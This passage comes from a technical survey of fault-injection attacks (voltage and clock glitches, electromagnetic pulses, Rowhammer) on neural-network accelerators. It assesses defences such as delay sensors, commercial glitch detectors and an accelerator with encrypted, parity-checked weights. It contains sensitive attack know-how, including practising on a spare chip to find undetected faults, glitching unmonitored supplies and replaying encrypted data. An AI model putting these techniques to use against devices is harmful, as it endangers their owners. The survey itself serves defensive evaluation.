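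About three-quarters of the alarms came from pulses that caused no fault. These alarms are useful warnings during an attack, but a system that shuts down at every alarm would often shut down when no fault had occurred.

#### Five detectors

Zussa and colleagues then used the alarms of five detectors spread across the chip. They scanned the chip with a broad probe, whose tip was more than half as wide as the chip, and a fine probe one-tenth as wide.

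| Probe | Pulse strength | Pulses that raised an alarm | Faults | Faults missed | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | Full | 32% | 1,995 | 0 | 100% |
| Broad | Half | 21% | 1,052 | 8 | 99.2% |
| Fine | Half | 6% | 133 | 12 | 91.0% |
| Fine | Less than half | 5.1% | 115 | 5 | 95.7% |

The broad probe's results fit the calculation above, since the detectors missed faults only when the pulses were weaker. The fine probe's field reached fewer detectors, so fewer pulses raised an alarm and more faults went undetected. The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, because it rests on only 12 and 5 missed faults.

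The detectors themselves added little to the area of the encryption circuit, 0.3% for one and 1.6% for five. The researchers chose the positions using only geometry and say that the best number and placement remain an open problem.

The five detectors on the 5.6 by 5 mm FPGA chip amount to one for every 5.6 mm². At the same density, a 400 mm² accelerator would need about 71 detectors, and the five on the FPGA still missed 9% of the faults from the fine probe. The right spacing would also depend on the chip's power wiring, which differs between an old FPGA and a modern ASIC.

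Coverage on an encryption circuit also measures something different from coverage on a neural network, because almost any wrong bit inside AES changes the encrypted output, while most random faults in a network leave its answer unchanged. It is unclear whether the pulses that escaped the detectors would harm an accelerator more or less than the average pulse.

### An attacker who practises on another chip

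Zussa and colleagues question whether an attack on the five detectors is practical, because an attacker would set off many alarms before causing an undetected fault. Their data support this for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the chip. With the fine probe at half strength, about 1,500 of roughly 25,500 pulses raised an alarm, and 12 caused an undetected fault.

If each pulse causes an undetected fault with probability $p_s$ and raises an alarm with probability $p_a$, the chance of an undetected fault before the first alarm is

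$$P = \frac{p_s}{p_s + p_a}$$

This is about 0.8% for a scan of random positions, so a chip that permanently shut down at the first alarm would stop more than 99% of attackers who scan this way.

An attacker who has already mapped an identical chip has a much better chance of success. Alarms don't matter on the attacker's own device, so the attacker can search it for a position and setting that produce undetected faults, then use only those on the victim's chip. If 10% of pulses at that position and setting cause an undetected fault and 5% raise an alarm, the chance of success before the first alarm rises to 67%. It would be 100% at the positions where the detector performed worst in the single-detector test.

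Tools for this kind of practice already exist. *EMMap* presents a systematic method for mapping where pulses cause faults on a microcontroller. *GlitchLab* (2026) describes two automated search methods for voltage glitches, both of which found the desired type of fault in every measured run on three boards. In *BarkBeetle*, Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) used voltage glitches to steal a decision tree, a simpler model than a neural network, from a microcontroller. They note that practising on a similar tree greatly narrows the search for working glitch settings.

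A map may not transfer perfectly between chips. Zussa and colleagues note that even identical detectors on one FPGA can trip at different thresholds because of small manufacturing variations. They did not repeat the test on a second chip or report how reliably the 12 undetected faults could be reproduced. Their argument therefore holds against an attacker who searches blindly but gives little assurance against one who has practised.

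### Attacks on commercial chips with glitch detectors

Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024. According to the Chaos Computer Club's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, it is one of the first generally available microcontrollers with glitch detectors. Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from it.

The chip has four detectors, each containing two storage cells that should always hold the same value. If a glitch flips only one cell, the mismatch raises an alarm. If it flips both, a delay in one cell's wiring should make their values differ at the next clock cycle.

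In *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025), IOActive applied voltage glitches to a chip running a simple loop. It counted a glitch as a success if it disturbed the loop without tripping any of the four detectors. The results varied greatly across the chip's four sensitivity settings.

| Sensitivity | Best rate of undetected success |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest | Almost 14% of glitches |
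| Second-lowest | Similar, with no alarms |
| Second-highest | Almost 7% of glitches |
| Highest | About 1 in 625,000 glitches |

These percentages are shares of all glitches fired, so subtracting them from 100% does not give coverage. If, for example, 1% of the glitches at the highest setting would have disturbed the loop, one undetected success in 625,000 attempts would mean the detectors caught about 99.98% of the disturbing glitches.

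Even so, the equipment could make about 30 attempts a second, so an undetected success took less than six hours on average. IOActive says it had ideal conditions, including modified power circuitry, a precise signal for timing the glitch and a program that repeated the vulnerable step every few clock cycles. It estimates that a real attack with the same technique could take several months.

#### Ways around the detectors

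Other attackers avoided the detectors by glitching a supply that the detectors do not monitor. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five successful attacks on the RP2350, four of which used fault injection. One of those four disturbed the unmonitored supply to the memory that holds the chip's security settings. Many accelerators also have separate supplies for memory, arithmetic and communication circuits, and a sensor on one supply may not respond to a glitch on another.

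A second attack exploited the clock speed. Muench and colleagues found that the detectors suited a 150 MHz clock, while the chip's USB boot program ran on a slower one. A guard delay also has to change with the clock speed. If the accelerator in the timing example halved its clock speed to save power without changing the guard delay, the clock would still be high 4.8 ns after each tick, and the alarm would sound continuously.

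Electromagnetic pulses also got past the detectors. Muench and colleagues explain that each detector measures conditions at one place on the chip, so it may not respond to a pulse somewhere else. Another attacker succeeded with a laser, whose effect is even more localised.

Raspberry Pi, the manufacturer, accepts much of this criticism. Its *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025, reports that the company paid the security firm Hextree to evaluate the chip. Hextree found that even with the detectors at their highest sensitivity, enough voltage glitches went undetected to make attacks feasible with some effort. It also found that localised pulses did not disturb the detectors. Raspberry Pi says it has lowered its estimate of how effective the detectors are.

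Nordic Semiconductor's *Glitch detector*, part of a datasheet for one of its nRF54 wireless chips, also describes detectors placed around the chip and tuned to trip before the logic fails. In 2025, the company issued a security advisory on the effectiveness of glitch detection in all revisions of the nRF54 series.

Attacks on these chips show how sensors perform in real products, but the attackers wanted to extract secrets or run unauthorised programs. The one machine-learning attack on an RP2350 described above did not test the chip's detectors, because Wang and colleagues had turned them off.

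### What the chip does after an alarm

An alarm protects the system only if the chip responds to it in a useful way. The RP2350 resets itself when an armed detector triggers, and the nRF54 chip either resets or reports an event to its software. A reset stops the current attempt but lets the attacker try again.

Limiting the number of alarms would lower an attacker's chance of success. If an RP2350 at the highest sensitivity shut down permanently after 100 alarms, and every failed attempt raised one, an attacker with IOActive's success rate would have about a 0.016% chance of an undetected success. But anyone who could trigger 100 alarms could also permanently disable the device, which might be acceptable for a bank card but not for a camera in a moving car.

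The owner of a chip may also be able to turn off the reset that a detector triggers. The RP2350 can report which detectors have tripped without resetting, and IOActive found this very useful for tuning its glitches. Engineers need this feature for testing, but it also helps an attacker practise on a spare chip.

When a sensor on an accelerator detects a glitch or pulse, the system could discard the current result and run the input again. That would be enough if a glitch disturbed only the arithmetic. An electromagnetic pulse may also have corrupted the stored model, so the system should then reload the model and its configuration from a verified copy before rerunning the input.

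A reload could be particularly useful when the accelerator is idle. In the experiment on the Neural Compute Stick 2, a sensor that detected a pulse between images could have triggered a reload before the next image arrived. The experiment had no such sensor, so it does not show how many of the damaging pulses one would have detected.

### Newer sensors

#### A voltage sensor exposed to a pulse

Ray, Ghosh and colleagues at Purdue University built separate detectors for clock and voltage glitches on a test chip (*A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection*, 2025). They argue that a clock-glitch detector alone may miss a voltage glitch or an electromagnetic pulse that corrupts data without disturbing the clock.

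One voltage detector responds to how quickly the supply voltage changes. An adjustable threshold filters out ordinary noise, and the detector raises an alarm within about 0.9 ns of the start of a glitch. It uses 1.27 microwatts, less than 1% of the power used by the small encryption circuit on the same chip.

The researchers also exposed the voltage detector to electromagnetic pulses, varying their power and the distance between the coil and the chip's supply. One pulse produced three successive dips in the supply voltage, and the detector flagged all three. They say this was the first time an on-chip detector had detected an electromagnetic attack. Zussa and colleagues had already detected pulses with circuits on an FPGA in 2014, so the claim can be true only for a detector built into a custom chip.

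This is one of the few tests of a single sensor against both voltage glitches and pulses, but the pulses were easy to detect because they disturbed the supply that the sensor monitors. A pulse from a fine probe over a multiplier far from the sensor might barely affect that supply. Ray and colleagues suggest placing several of these small detectors around a chip to catch local attacks, but they did not test this.

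The clock detector's coverage also depends on which glitches are counted. The researchers tried 12 types of clock glitch at nine widths, with 100 glitches for each combination. The detector missed 2,607 of the 10,800 glitches, or 24%. They report that it made no errors in the ranges where glitches were most effective against the encryption circuit. An accelerator has different paths and slack, so glitches that are harmless to that circuit might still cause faults in a multiply-accumulate unit.

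#### A learned detector that reads the clock

Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise voltage glitches from their effect on a microcontroller's clock signal (*Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, 2024). They recorded the clock with an oscilloscope during 10,488 runs. Most glitches had no visible effect on the program, but 6.00% of runs ended in a reset and 1.35% produced a wrong result.

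The network sorted the recordings into three classes: no glitch, a glitch that left the device running, and a glitch that reset it. It classified 99.20% of them correctly and never labeled a normal recording as a glitch. It correctly identified 99.91% of the glitches that left the device running.

The data selection probably made the task easier. To balance the three classes, Gambra and colleagues kept only strong glitches among those that caused a reset, and only fairly weak ones among those that left the device running. Some of the stronger glitches they removed from the second group had produced wrong results. The 99.91% is also a share of glitches rather than faults, so it doesn't show how many wrong results the detector would catch.

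The network analysed recordings after the experiment instead of monitoring the chip in real time. The recordings came from one model of microcontroller, and the researchers tested only voltage glitches. A local electromagnetic pulse could corrupt a multiplier without visibly changing the clock, a risk that Ray and colleagues warn applies to clock-based detection in general.

#### Delay sensors on FPGAs

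Unlike the guard delay, which gives only a yes-or-no result, a time-to-digital converter gives a number. It sends a signal along a chain of gates and records how far the signal travels in a fixed time. The signal travels a shorter distance when the voltage is lower.

In *PicoEMP*, O'Flynn used such a converter on a small FPGA to compare the internal effects of voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and pulses applied directly to a chip's silicon. The electromagnetic tool cost less than $50 to build. The converter only took measurements in these experiments, but a system could use the same readings to raise an alarm.

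Sensors that give a numerical reading can each have their own threshold, which could compensate for manufacturing variation. Gambra and colleagues cite earlier work that used machine learning to set such thresholds and notably improved the detection of electromagnetic pulses.

On a shared FPGA, a tenant could build delay sensors next to its own accelerator to detect voltage attacks. However, the attacker in *DeepStrike* used the same kind of sensor to find out which layer a neighbour's network was running. A cloud provider that banned these sensors to prevent spying would also take away this means of detection.

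#### Protecting the sensor

Sensors can themselves fail under attack. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of faults in hardware that detects malicious software, notes that attackers have disabled on-chip sensors in manufactured devices by lowering the supply voltage. A system that treats the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety would miss this failure. A sensor that sends a regular signal while it is working would make the failure easier to detect.

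A sensor can also be combined with a check on the data. *Coil-Based Detection and Concurrent Error Correction Against EMFI* (Uhle, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studies a coil-based pulse detector together with error correction on a prototype ASIC. The error correction could complement the coil by repairing small faults from pulses too weak or too local for the coil to detect. The design protects encryption circuits, so it would need separate testing on an accelerator.

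### Rowhammer and altered model files

Sensors on an accelerator cannot detect Rowhammer, because the attack takes place inside a separate DRAM chip and does not disturb the accelerator's voltage or clock. The multiply-accumulate units process a corrupted weight correctly and on time, so a sensor's guard delay stays within the clock period and triggers no alarm.

Adding voltage sensors to the DRAM chip would probably not help much, since the supply can stay within its normal range during the attack. The memory protections described earlier, which respond to how often programs open each row, are better suited to this attack.

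A glitch sensor is even less likely to detect an altered model file. The attacker may have changed the file days earlier on another computer, and loading it causes no physical disturbance. A backdoor planted during training also causes no disturbance unless an attacker triggers it with a glitch or pulse.

A sensor can detect a pulse only while it is happening. If it misses a pulse that corrupts a stored weight, its later readings will look normal even though every answer uses that weight. The sensor also has no power while the device is switched off, so it would miss any change made to weights in flash memory during that time. When the device starts again, only a check of the stored data can find those changes.

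## An accelerator chip that combines encrypted weights with a fault sensor

Sensors and weight checks miss different faults, so a chip with both should miss fewer. In *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, Maji, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a 28 nm chip in which one small cipher decrypts the weights so that the chip can check them, and also acts as a fault sensor while the network runs. They call the chip the first ASIC demonstration of an energy-efficient neural network accelerator with built-in fault-attack detection.

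The test application was a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. The card reader extracts features from the print and sends them to the card, where the accelerator reads the model from DRAM and accepts or rejects the user. An attacker could disturb the features or the model on their way to the chip, or disturb the calculation itself.

### Parity under encryption

Ordinary parity misses two flips in the same weight. Maji and colleagues avoid this problem by encrypting the weights together with their parity bits. The owner prepares the model as follows:

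1. Replace the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight with a parity bit, chosen so that the weight contains an even number of ones.
2. Take 64 weights and rearrange their bits into eight rows. The first row holds the top bit of every weight, the next row holds the second-highest bit of every weight, and so on down to the parity bits.
3. Encrypt each row separately.

The chip reverses these steps when it loads the weights. It decrypts the eight rows, puts the weights back together and checks the parity of all 64. The same procedure protects the network's inputs.

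The cipher is Craft, which encrypts 64 bits at a time, so each row fills exactly one block. It uses 32 rounds of scrambling, a 128-bit secret key and a 64-bit public number called a tweak (Hadipour, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2019, *Comprehensive Security Analysis of CRAFT*). Maji and colleagues use the memory address as the tweak, so the same row encrypts differently at different addresses.

Parity needs no extra memory because it replaces one of the bits in each weight. A separate 64-bit checksum for each group of 64 weights would take up 12.5% more memory. Parity does reduce precision, since each weight effectively has seven bits instead of eight, but Maji and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy was almost negligible. The loss would probably be larger for a network with 4-bit weights.

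#### Changes to one row or several

With a fixed key and tweak, no two encrypted rows decrypt to the same result, so any change to an encrypted row changes at least one decrypted bit. If the other seven rows are intact, the weight containing that bit has exactly one wrong bit and fails its parity check, so the chip always detects the change, however many encrypted bits the attacker flipped.

If two rows change, a weight passes only if its two affected bits are both wrong or both right. In a smaller example with four 4-bit weights, 1100, 0110, 1010 and 0011, the top bits form the row 1010 and the second-highest bits form the row 1100.

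| Rows changed | Top row after decryption | Second row after decryption | Weights that fail parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1010 | 1100 | None |
| Top row only | 0011 | 1100 | First and fourth |
| Both, in different places | 0011 | 1111 | First and third |
| Both, in the same places | 0011 | 0101 | None (missed) |

To escape detection, the changes in the two decrypted rows must match in all 64 positions. If decryption turns the attacker's flips into random changes, the chance of a match is

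$$\frac{1}{2^{64}-1} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-20}$$

The chance of a miss is about the same when more than two rows change, because the changes must still cancel in every weight. Maji and colleagues give nearly the same number, $0.5^{64}$, for any altered group. That is slightly too high when only one row changes, since the chance of a miss is then zero.

The assumption of random changes is weaker for some keys. Leander and Rasoolzadeh (2021), in *Weak Tweak-Keys for the CRAFT Block Cipher*, identify a class of keys for which Craft is less resistant to differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a change on one side of a cipher affects the other. To exploit this, an attacker would presumably have to flip exact bits in at least two encrypted rows, which takes far more control than a pulse provides.

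#### What encryption adds to a weight check

Progressive bit search finds the bits that do the most damage when flipped, but encryption stops the attacker from flipping them individually. One flip in an encrypted row changes about half of its 64 decrypted bits, so about 32 weights fail their parity checks.

Encryption also helps detect repetitive corruption. Breier and colleagues' pulses filled whole memory rows with a single repeated byte, which could get past some of the weight checks described earlier. On this chip, that byte would decrypt differently at every address, so the chance of a miss should stay near $10^{-20}$ per group.

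The packet-duplication attack in *Deep-Dup* should fail too, because the chip would decrypt the duplicated weights with the wrong address. A corrupted DMA descriptor is harder to judge. The wrong block will decrypt correctly and pass if the chip takes the tweak from the address it actually reads, but will fail if the chip uses the address it was supposed to read.

However, encryption makes an ignored fault worse. A single bit flip that would have changed one weight slightly now changes about 32 weights, so the chip must not use the data after an alarm. Maji and colleagues let the chip request the data again and alert the user if errors continue. This works for a fault on the bus, but if Rowhammer has changed the copy in DRAM, every new request returns the same corrupted data. The attacker can then stop the device from working but cannot make it accept the wrong person.

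The newer hardware checker by Rahaman and colleagues puts parity bits in the same place but does not encrypt the weights. Each group of 16 weights has 14 parity bits, which the checker masks with a secret sequence. A thoroughly scrambled group has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing the check. The circuit that generates the sequence is very small, but anyone who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. Rahaman and colleagues say that a lightweight block cipher would solve this but would take up more chip area.

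### The cipher as a sensor

A glitch can still corrupt the arithmetic after the weights have passed their parity check. Maji and colleagues therefore run the cipher at the same time as the network and watch the cipher for errors. A disturbance that reaches both circuits should corrupt the cipher's internal state, the 64 bits it scrambles in each round.

A second small circuit keeps one parity bit for every four bits of this state and updates it as the cipher runs. If the state and its parity disagree, the chip raises an error flag. In *CRAFT*, Beierle, Leander and colleagues (2019) designed the cipher to make this kind of protection efficient. They originally intended the protection to stop attackers from using faults to work out the secret key.

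In one recorded example, a pulse struck while the unprotected chip was computing one neuron, and the error spread to the next neuron and changed the decision. The protected chip raised the flag and did not start the next neuron. It can then repeat the faulty computation.

The sensor does not need separate checks for multiplication, addition and ReLU. It could in principle also respond to the clock glitch that Malik and colleagues aimed at the step that picks the final class.

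#### Area and energy

Together, the two mechanisms added 5.9% to the chip's area. At the chip's lowest voltage and clock speed, they raised the energy for one multiply-accumulate operation by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules.

Repeating the arithmetic uses more resources than combining encrypted weights with a fault sensor. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes an accelerator for satellites that can switch on redundant computation for critical tasks. It is 15% larger in area than an unprotected version. With redundancy on, throughput falls by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, so each operation takes about 2.1 times as much energy. However, redundant computation can detect a fault confined to one processing element, whereas the chip with encrypted weights detects a fault only if it also disturbs the cipher.

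The 5.9% figure is also for a small accelerator with 16 processing elements. One cipher would take up a smaller share of a larger accelerator, but much of the arithmetic would be farther from it. A larger accelerator might need several ciphers anyway to decrypt its weights fast enough, and designers could spread them across the chip as additional sensors.

### What zero misses allow

Maji and colleagues first turned off the protections and searched for the place where electromagnetic pulses affected the chip most. They then turned the protections on and attacked again. They made 100,000 attempts each on the model, the inputs and the computation, and report that the chip detected all of them. For the model, they concentrated on the biases because errors there reduced accuracy most. The chip's check therefore covers biases, which many other weight checks leave out. They do not say whether they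 caused the errors in the model and inputs with pulses or by altering the data directly.

In March 2024, Maji, Lee and colleagues published an extended version, *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, which also covers clock glitches. In a survey that Maji co-wrote, Lee and colleagues report that the sensor detected all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches.

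A test without misses does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If each fault escapes independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Test | Attempts | Misses | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
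| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the model | 100,000 | 0 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Errors in the inputs | 100,000 | 0 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Pulses during computation | 100,000 | 0 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Clock glitches | 3,000,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For the model and inputs, the miss rate calculated from the cipher is far lower than any experiment could confirm, so those tests mainly show that the circuit works as designed. The sensor's miss rate can't be calculated this way, so the upper limit from testing matters more. At a miss rate of 3 in 100,000, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have a 26% chance of causing at least one undetected fault. If the card shut down permanently after ten alarms, the chance would be about 0.03%.

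The limit applies only to independent faults of the kind tested. Repeating a pulse at one position gives only weak evidence about other positions, where a sensor may miss every fault, as Zussa and colleagues found. The sensor also may not be weakest where pulses do the most damage to an unprotected chip. An attacker with a spare chip would leave the protections on and look for faults that raise no alarm. If Maji and colleagues had fired 100 pulses at each of 1,000 random positions without a miss, they could have said with 95% confidence that the sensor missed every fault at no more than about 0.3% of positions.

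It is also unclear how many of the pulses would have changed the network's answer. If only one in ten would have, the test contained 10,000 harmful faults, and the upper limit for those would be 3 in 10,000.

### Faults outside the tests

Every test ended in complete detection, so this chip has no demonstrated blind spots. Its likely blind spots can be inferred from its design, with varying certainty.

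#### Smaller coils

The coil in the 2023 tests was 4 mm wide. An accelerator with 16 processing elements takes up little silicon at 28 nm, so the pulse probably disturbed the cipher and the arithmetic together. A finer coil or a laser might disturb only a multiplier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the sensor cannot detect such a precise fault. The clock glitches in the extended paper do not test this case because they affect everything that shares the clock.

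A pulse between two inferences could also be a problem, because the sensor runs alongside the computation and may be inactive when the accelerator is idle. If the chip kept decrypted weights in a buffer for the next input, a pulse could change them after their parity check and before the sensor started again. Loading and checking the weights for every input would prevent this but use more energy.

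#### Two flips in one parity group

The sensor's parity bits each cover four bits of the cipher's state. A fault that flips two or all four bits of a group leaves its parity unchanged. Of the 15 ways to change a four-bit group, seven have this property. If a pulse scrambled the whole state at random in a single step, all 16 groups would keep the correct parity with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}$$

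At that rate, 100,000 pulses would have about a 22% chance of producing no misses, so the 2023 result does not rule the rate out. A glitch that corrupts several successive steps would be easier to detect.

Lee and colleagues instead describe the sensor as the encrypt-and-decrypt loop mentioned earlier, which should close this gap. Every correct step is reversible, so a wrong state stays wrong unless another fault happens to undo it. The final comparison detects both even and odd numbers of bit flips, but only at the end of the loop. If the chip performs one round per clock cycle, 32 rounds of encryption and 32 of decryption take 64 cycles, or 2.6 microseconds at 25 MHz. The chip would have to hold back its output until the comparison finished.

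The weights have a similar weakness after decryption. If two bits of one weight flip between decryption and the parity check, the weight still passes. Encryption no longer helps at that point, so detection depends on whether the disturbance also affects the sensor.

#### Voltage glitches

In 2023, Maji and colleagues left out clock and voltage attacks because these require direct access to the hardware. This reason is weak for smart cards with contacts, because the card reader supplies their power and usually their clock. The extended paper adds clock attacks. Its abstract names clock glitches and electromagnetic pulses as the attacks, but Lee and colleagues mention no voltage test in their account of the results.

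A voltage drop may reach both the cipher and the arithmetic without making both fail. In the earlier timing example, a 10% drop made the slowest arithmetic path miss its 5.0 ns deadline. Suppose the cipher's slowest path needs only 4.0 ns. The same drop would lengthen that to about 4.6 ns, so the cipher would still meet the deadline while the arithmetic failed. The voltage would have to drop by about 18% before the cipher failed.

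A guard delay avoids this problem by design, but the 2023 paper does not report a comparable margin for the cipher. The clock-glitch results suggest that the cipher fails at least as easily as the arithmetic, if the 3 million glitches included some that were barely strong enough to cause a fault. In that case, the chip would probably also detect a voltage drop across its whole area, but it could miss a drop confined to the multipliers.

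#### Changes before encryption

Parity and encryption protect whatever weights the owner supplies, including weights an attacker has already altered. The owner computes correct parity bits for the altered weights and encrypts them, so the chip always accepts them. The chip also always accepts altered weights from an attacker who has obtained the key. Both conclusions follow from the design, so no test with pulses or clock glitches could change them.

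The sensor might still help against the fault-triggered backdoors of Hommes and colleagues, because the chip would raise an alarm if the triggering pulse also disturbed the cipher. However, those triggers depend on precise faults, which the cipher is most likely to miss.

#### Replayed data

An attacker who controls the bus can record encrypted data and send it again later. If the key and address have not changed, the old data decrypts correctly and passes every parity check. The attacker could therefore restore an earlier version of the model after the owner has replaced it.

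Replay is a more immediate danger for the thumbprint card, because the inputs go through the same check. If the reader encrypts every print with the same key and tweaks, an attacker could record the owner's encrypted features once and resend them to be accepted. The sensor would not respond, because the attack needs no fault in the chip.

As Maji and colleagues describe it, the design has no version number or other way to tell whether data is current. Craft's 64-bit tweak has room for one, since a small device needs far fewer than 64 bits for its memory addresses. The remaining bits could hold a counter that changes with each model update and each thumbprint, so old data would fail to decrypt properly. The chip would have to keep the current count where an attacker could not reset it.

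## Does coverage measured on one fault model carry over to another?

A detector's published coverage applies to a new kind of fault only if that fault disturbs whatever the detector checks. Few experiments have tested this directly. In the table below, measured results have citations, and inferred results are based on how the detector works. "Unknown" means that neither a measurement nor the design shows whether the coverage carries over.

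| Detector | Weight bit flips | Voltage glitches | Clock glitches | Electromagnetic pulses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight checksum | Measured: *RADAR*, 96% of flips; *HASHTAG*, all 300 attacks | Inferred: misses arithmetic faults | Inferred: misses arithmetic faults | Inferred: catches large changes to stored weights, misses arithmetic faults |
| Error-correcting memory | Measured: *GPUThor*, 94 errors reported, one silently miscorrected | Inferred: misses arithmetic faults | Inferred: misses arithmetic faults | Inferred: many alarms, some wrong corrections |
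| Arithmetic checksum | Inferred: catches flips only if the owner added up the weights in advance | Inferred: catches most wrong sums, can miss repeated results | Inferred: catches most wrong sums, misses a wrong final choice | Unknown |
| Small checker network | Measured: *DeepDyve*, 98–100% of wrong answers from chosen flips | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Activation statistics | Measured: Köylü and colleagues, 53–94% of wrong answers from random faults | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
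| Reference images | Measured: Köylü and colleagues, nearly all harmful faults, but apparently with each image as its own reference | Inferred: misses transient faults between checks | Inferred: misses transient faults between checks | Inferred: one image catches about 90% of lasting collapses |
| Double computation with random numbers | Inferred: misses flips, since both copies use the same weight | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: Hommes and colleagues, no successful fault in 500 pulses |
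| Loop and probability checks on softmax | Inferred: misses flips | Measured: *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, every attack on softmax | Measured: same source, every attack on softmax | Unknown |
| Timer on the host | Inferred: misses flips that cause no crash | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, 18–54% of pulses that had an effect |
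| Delay sensors | Inferred: misses flips | Measured: Zussa and colleagues, alarm before the first fault | Measured: Zussa and colleagues, alarm before the first fault | Measured: Zussa and colleagues, 91–100% with five sensors |
| Encrypted weights with a cipher as sensor | Measured: Maji and colleagues, no misses for altered model data | Unknown | Measured: Lee and colleagues, no misses | Measured: Maji and colleagues, no misses |

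No detector has a measurement in all four columns. Delay sensors and the chip with encrypted weights have the most, with three each. The percentages cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the experiments had little in common. Most of the weight-flip results come from simulation, the delay sensors protected an encryption circuit, and the double computation and softmax checks ran on microcontrollers.

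### Average and worst-case coverage

Suppose a test draws a share $p_i$ of its faults from class $i$, and the detector flags a share $c_i$ of the faults in that class. The overall coverage is a weighted average:

$$C = \sum_i p_i\, c_i$$

The tester chooses the shares $p_i$, but an attacker can put every fault into a single class. If $R$ is the set of classes the attacker can reach, the figure that matters for security is

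$$C_{\text{worst}} = \min_{i \in R} c_i$$

A weight checksum might detect 99.9% of weight flips but no arithmetic faults. If its designers tested it only on weight flips, they would report 99.9% coverage. The measured coverage would be much lower if the tests also included many arithmetic faults.

| Weight flips in the test | Arithmetic faults in the test | Average coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (the published test) | 0% | 99.9% |
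| 90% | 10% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

Worst-case coverage is also 99.9% against an attacker who can only use Rowhammer, but it is zero against one who can glitch the clock. Injecting another million weight flips would make the 99.9% estimate more precise but would not reveal this gap.

Worst-case coverage also depends on how finely the tester divides the faults. *RADAR* catches all single flips in a top bit but only about a quarter of single flips at random positions, so "weight flips" is too broad a class for measuring its coverage. The single delay sensor that Zussa and colleagues tested caught 96% of faults overall but none at a few coil positions. The test needs a separate result for each bit position or part of the chip that an attacker can target.

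An attacker with only one attempt may do better with a fault class that has higher coverage. Suppose 80% of faults in one class change the answer and the detector flags 95% of those, so 4% of attempts succeed undetected. In another class, only 2% of faults change the answer, but the detector flags none of them, so 2% of attempts succeed undetected. If the device shuts down at the first alarm, an attacker who keeps trying the first class succeeds only about 5% of the time, because 76% of attempts raise an alarm. In the second class, the attacker can keep trying, and 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

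For radiation and other random errors, the average is the right measure as long as the shares match the real hardware. Jonckers and colleagues found that flips in the 32-bit registers inside a systolic array did less damage as the array grew, so shares that suit a small test array may be wrong for a full-size accelerator.

### Conditions for coverage to carry over

A detector flags a new kind of fault if four conditions hold:

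1. The fault, or its effect, passes through the point that the detector checks.
2. The check is running at that moment, or runs later while the effect is still there.
3. The fault leaves a pattern that the check can distinguish from correct operation.
4. The checking circuit, its stored values and its alarm still work.

Coverage of the new class is the share of its faults that meet all four. If $s_1$ is the share that meets the first condition, $s_2$ the share of those that also meets the second, and so on, then

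$$c_{\text{new}} = s_1\, s_2\, s_3\, s_4$$

Fairly small losses add up. If each share is 95%, coverage is only 81%.

#### From clock glitches to voltage glitches

A delay sensor that works against clock glitches should also work against a voltage glitch that affects the whole chip, because it meets all four conditions. It shares its supply with the logic, takes a sample in every clock cycle, responds to a longer guard delay just as it does to a shorter clock period, and keeps working through a moderate voltage drop. Measurements by Zussa and colleagues agree with this reasoning.

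A pulse from a fine coil can break the first condition because too little of the disturbance reaches the sensor. The specially shaped clock glitches that Askeland and colleagues used against similar detectors probably break the third condition.

#### From memory flips to faults anywhere in a GPU

Error-correcting memory reliably corrects single flipped bits, but this protection carries over poorly to faults elsewhere in a chip. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed two Nvidia GPU models to a neutron beam while the GPUs ran neural networks. Neutrons strike arithmetic and control circuits as well as memory, although they are not an attack. On the older GPU, the researchers compared runs with error correction on and off.

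Earlier work had found that error correction reduces silent errors in plain matrix multiplication about tenfold. For the three networks tested in the beam, it reduced them by only 13.6% to 22%. Many of the bit flips it corrected would not have affected the network's answer. Faults in the arithmetic and scheduling circuits did not pass through the protected memory, so error correction could not catch them.

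Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also conclude that error correction did not reduce the errors that changed an answer. For YOLOv1, a network that finds objects in images, these made up 8% of silent errors with error correction off and 61% with it on. Those shares imply six times as many answer-changing errors with error correction on, even though the total number of silent errors fell. Error correction is unlikely to cause such an increase, so it is safer to conclude only that it did not reduce these errors.

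A check that runs only when a device loads its model fails the second condition instead if a pulse arrives later.

### How well simulated flips represent physical faults

Simulated bit flips can be misleading even when they occur in the right part of the accelerator, though some comparisons are reassuring. *MRFI* (2023) describes a tool that flips bits in a network's values in software. Its results followed the same trends as those of Saca-FI, a slower simulator that includes the accelerator's architecture. The comparison covered single and multiple flips in VGG-16, an image classifier, run with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

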